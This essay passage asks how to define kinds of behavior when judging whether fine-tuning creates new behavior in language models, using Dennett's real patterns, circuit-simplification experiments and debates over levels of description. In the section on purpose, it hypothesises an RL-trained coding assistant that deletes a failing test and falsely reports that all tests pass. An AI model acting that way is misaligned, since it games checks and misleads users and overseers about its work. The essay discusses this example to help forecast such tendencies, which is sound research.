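It is easy to do the same with kinds of behavior. Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 long answers from a base model and 1,000 from a fine-tuned one, and no answer occurs twice. She calls an answer "listed" if it is among the fine-tuned model's 1,000. Giving listed answers then seems to be a new behavior created by fine-tuning, since only the fine-tuned model did it, but she would get the same result if the second model were an exact copy of the first.

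A contrived description can also make a new behavior look old. If a fine-tuned model starts to write in a code that the base model never used, a defender of the reweighting thesis can define the behavior as "writes in the code or opens with a greeting". The base model opens with a greeting 10 percent of the time, so under that definition it already showed the behavior.

### What makes a kind worth using

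Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to reject such kinds. Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a list of every detail. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on the state of their neighbors. A five-cell arrangement called the glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. An observer who recognizes a glider can immediately predict that it will be 100 squares away after 400 steps, while one who follows single cells has to apply the rule 400 times. The quick prediction fails if the glider hits something. Dennett accepted some errors in exchange for simplicity, and thought that two observers could reasonably choose different trade-offs.

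By this standard, "reasons backward from the result" is a good kind because it predicts a great deal about thousands of solutions. "Listed" is a bad kind because, although it fits the first 1,000 answers perfectly, almost certainly none of the fine-tuned model's next 1,000 answers will be listed.

List (2016), in *Levels*, proposes one framework for levels of description, explanation and reality, and uses it to ask whether levels form a single hierarchy with a fundamental one at the bottom. For a model's outputs, the exact string is the lowest level, but the levels above it don't form a single hierarchy. For example, a researcher can group answers by method or by correctness, and neither grouping is higher because neither property determines the other. The researcher therefore has to choose which differences between outputs to keep, as well as how many.

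### Rules for choosing

The most obvious rule is to fix the kinds of behavior before seeing what training did. This excludes "listed", since the list doesn't exist yet. But two teams that fix different kinds in advance can honestly reach opposite verdicts about the same model. The rule also makes it hard to record a strategy nobody expected, such as merging steps, because it has no category. One remedy is to read the answers from one training run, write down definitions of whatever seems new, and then count those kinds in the base model's answers and in those from a second, independent run.

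Someone who has seen similar training runs can pick a suitable category in advance, so a stricter rule is to define kinds without any reference to the results of training. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) offer such a scheme in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*. They took 14 domains and 91 subskills from research on human cognition, ranging from attention to moral reasoning, and adapted them to what can be observed in language models.

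Such a scheme is hard to rig, but it may be too coarse. Forward reasoning, backward reasoning and merged steps would presumably all count as reasoning, so a researcher using the 14 domains would find nothing new in any of the strategy experiments. Human categories may also fit models badly. Fang and colleagues point out that models can do well on tasks people consider advanced while failing at counting. They also say that their method of building the scheme doesn't validate the dependencies it proposes between capabilities.

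A third rule addresses this weakness by preferring the kinds that best predict what the model will do in new cases. The Boolean circuits of Abdulsalam and colleagues show how one could apply it. After practicing two simplifications that drop a constant part of an expression, their model handled 7 of 9 circuits that allowed a third simplification of this type and none of 11 that allowed a different type. Three descriptions of what it learned make different predictions about these 20 cases:

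| What the model learned, on this description | Prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The two simplifications it practiced | Fails on all 20 | 13 of 20 |
| To drop any part whose value never changes | Succeeds on 9, fails on 11 | 18 of 20 |
| The laws of Boolean algebra | Succeeds on all 20 | 7 of 20 |

The middle description does best. But it is easy to write a description that fits known results, so a fair test would use further cases, such as simplifying $X \wedge (Y \vee \neg Y)$ to $X$.

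Researchers can have a program find the description. *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search* (2016) recorded what robots did on several training tasks and learned a description of behavior from the records. On other mazes, searches that used the learned description did better than searches that used descriptions written by people.

But predicting transfer isn't enough. A complete copy of the fine-tuned model predicts its behavior better than any description but explains nothing, so the rule must also include Dennett's preference for short descriptions. Which description predicts best also depends on which new cases the researcher tries. If all the new circuits had been of the first type, "the laws of Boolean algebra" would have done as well as the middle description. Even a description that predicts the fine-tuned model perfectly doesn't show whether the base model already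 behaved that way.

Researchers have to sample the base model to find that out, and they should state how many attempts they allowed, as the idea of accessible support requires. This test is informative only for kinds that already satisfy the other rules. The base model would fail to produce a listed answer within any feasible number of attempts, so "listed" passes this rule easily, but that doesn't make it a suitable kind.

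A claim that met all four conditions would be specific enough for anyone who doubted it to know which experiment to run. It might read: "The base model never dropped a constant part in one step in 100,000 attempts on circuits where this was possible. After RL, the model did so on most such circuits, including types not used in the RL training."

### The purpose decides

Several groupings may pass these rules, and the choice between them then depends on what the answer is for. For example, if a coding assistant trained with RL fails a test, deletes it, and reports that all tests pass, whether that behavior counts as new depends on who is asking.

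Someone tracing the source of the text needs to look at word sequences. If the assistant's report contains a 100-word passage from a particular software manual, the overlap is strong evidence that the manual was in the training data. Knowing that the assistant has the skill of writing reports, or the strategy of hiding failures, would not help, because it could have learned either from many different documents. However, exact matching misses close paraphrases.

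A developer deciding whether to spend money on pretraining data or on RL should usually describe behavior in terms of skills. If the assistant can't repair the fault that made the test fail, the developer needs to know how often the base model repairs such faults. RL can reinforce successful repairs if the run is likely to sample plenty of them. If it will probably sample none, the developer would do better to buy text or worked examples that teach the repair. Strategies also matter to this decision when the model has the skill but fails because it lacks a habit such as checking. Gandhi and colleagues had success choosing pretraining text by the habits it displayed.

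Forecasting what training may bring out requires describing behavior at the level of strategies and policies. The assistant already had every skill it used, since deleting a file and writing "all tests pass" are both elementary. A forecaster who listed only skills would therefore find nothing to worry about. The danger is a tendency to delete tests whenever they fail, which users would encounter across thousands of projects. The forecaster has to look for this tendency by giving the base model many situations in which a test fails and comparing how it behaves when deletion would and wouldn't hide the failure.

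| Purpose | Useful level | What the other levels miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the source of a text | Word sequences | A shared skill or strategy has too many possible sources |
| Choosing between pretraining data and RL | Skills | New wording says nothing about which abilities are missing |
| Forecasting what training may bring out | Strategies and policies | Harmless skills can serve a harmful policy |

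### Is one level the right one?

Some writers think one unit has priority. In biology, *Rebuilding ships while at sea* defends a version of Müller and Wagner's view, in which evolutionary novelties are individualized characters that aren't homologous to any character in the ancestor. Brown's *Identifying Behavioral Novelty* (2014) extends the approach from anatomy to behavior, with criteria based on those behavioral ecologists use to recognize homology. For language models, Fang and colleagues argue that the unit should be capabilities rather than tasks, because a task score shows that a model failed but not why.

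Others doubt that the general question has an answer. LibreTexts states that no single definition of novelty can be defended, and Brigandt and Love think that a consensus definition may not even be desirable. Qu argues that whether RL creates a skill cannot be answered without reference to the state of the base model. The blog post *Notes on novelty 6* observes that biologists traditionally treat the organism as the standard unit, though the colony is a better unit for some insects, and warns against mistaking a convenient level of description for an absolute one.

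Philosophers disagree about whether levels exist outside our descriptions. Heil, in *Levels of reality*, argues that people come to believe in levels by inferring features of the world from how they talk about it. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, defends many separate uses of the word against those who would abandon it. Researchers can study fine-tuning without resolving this disagreement, because a grouping can predict a model's behavior well whether or not it corresponds to a level of reality.

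The skeptics are right that "Did fine-tuning create a new behavior?" has no answer until someone specifies the base model, the kinds and the budget. But some choices of kinds are better than others. "Listed" fails for every purpose because it predicts nothing, and one description of the circuit model predicted its behavior much better than the other two. A defender of one privileged level would need to show that it gives the best answers about where a text came from, what to spend money on and what a model will do next. The deleted test suggests that no level does.
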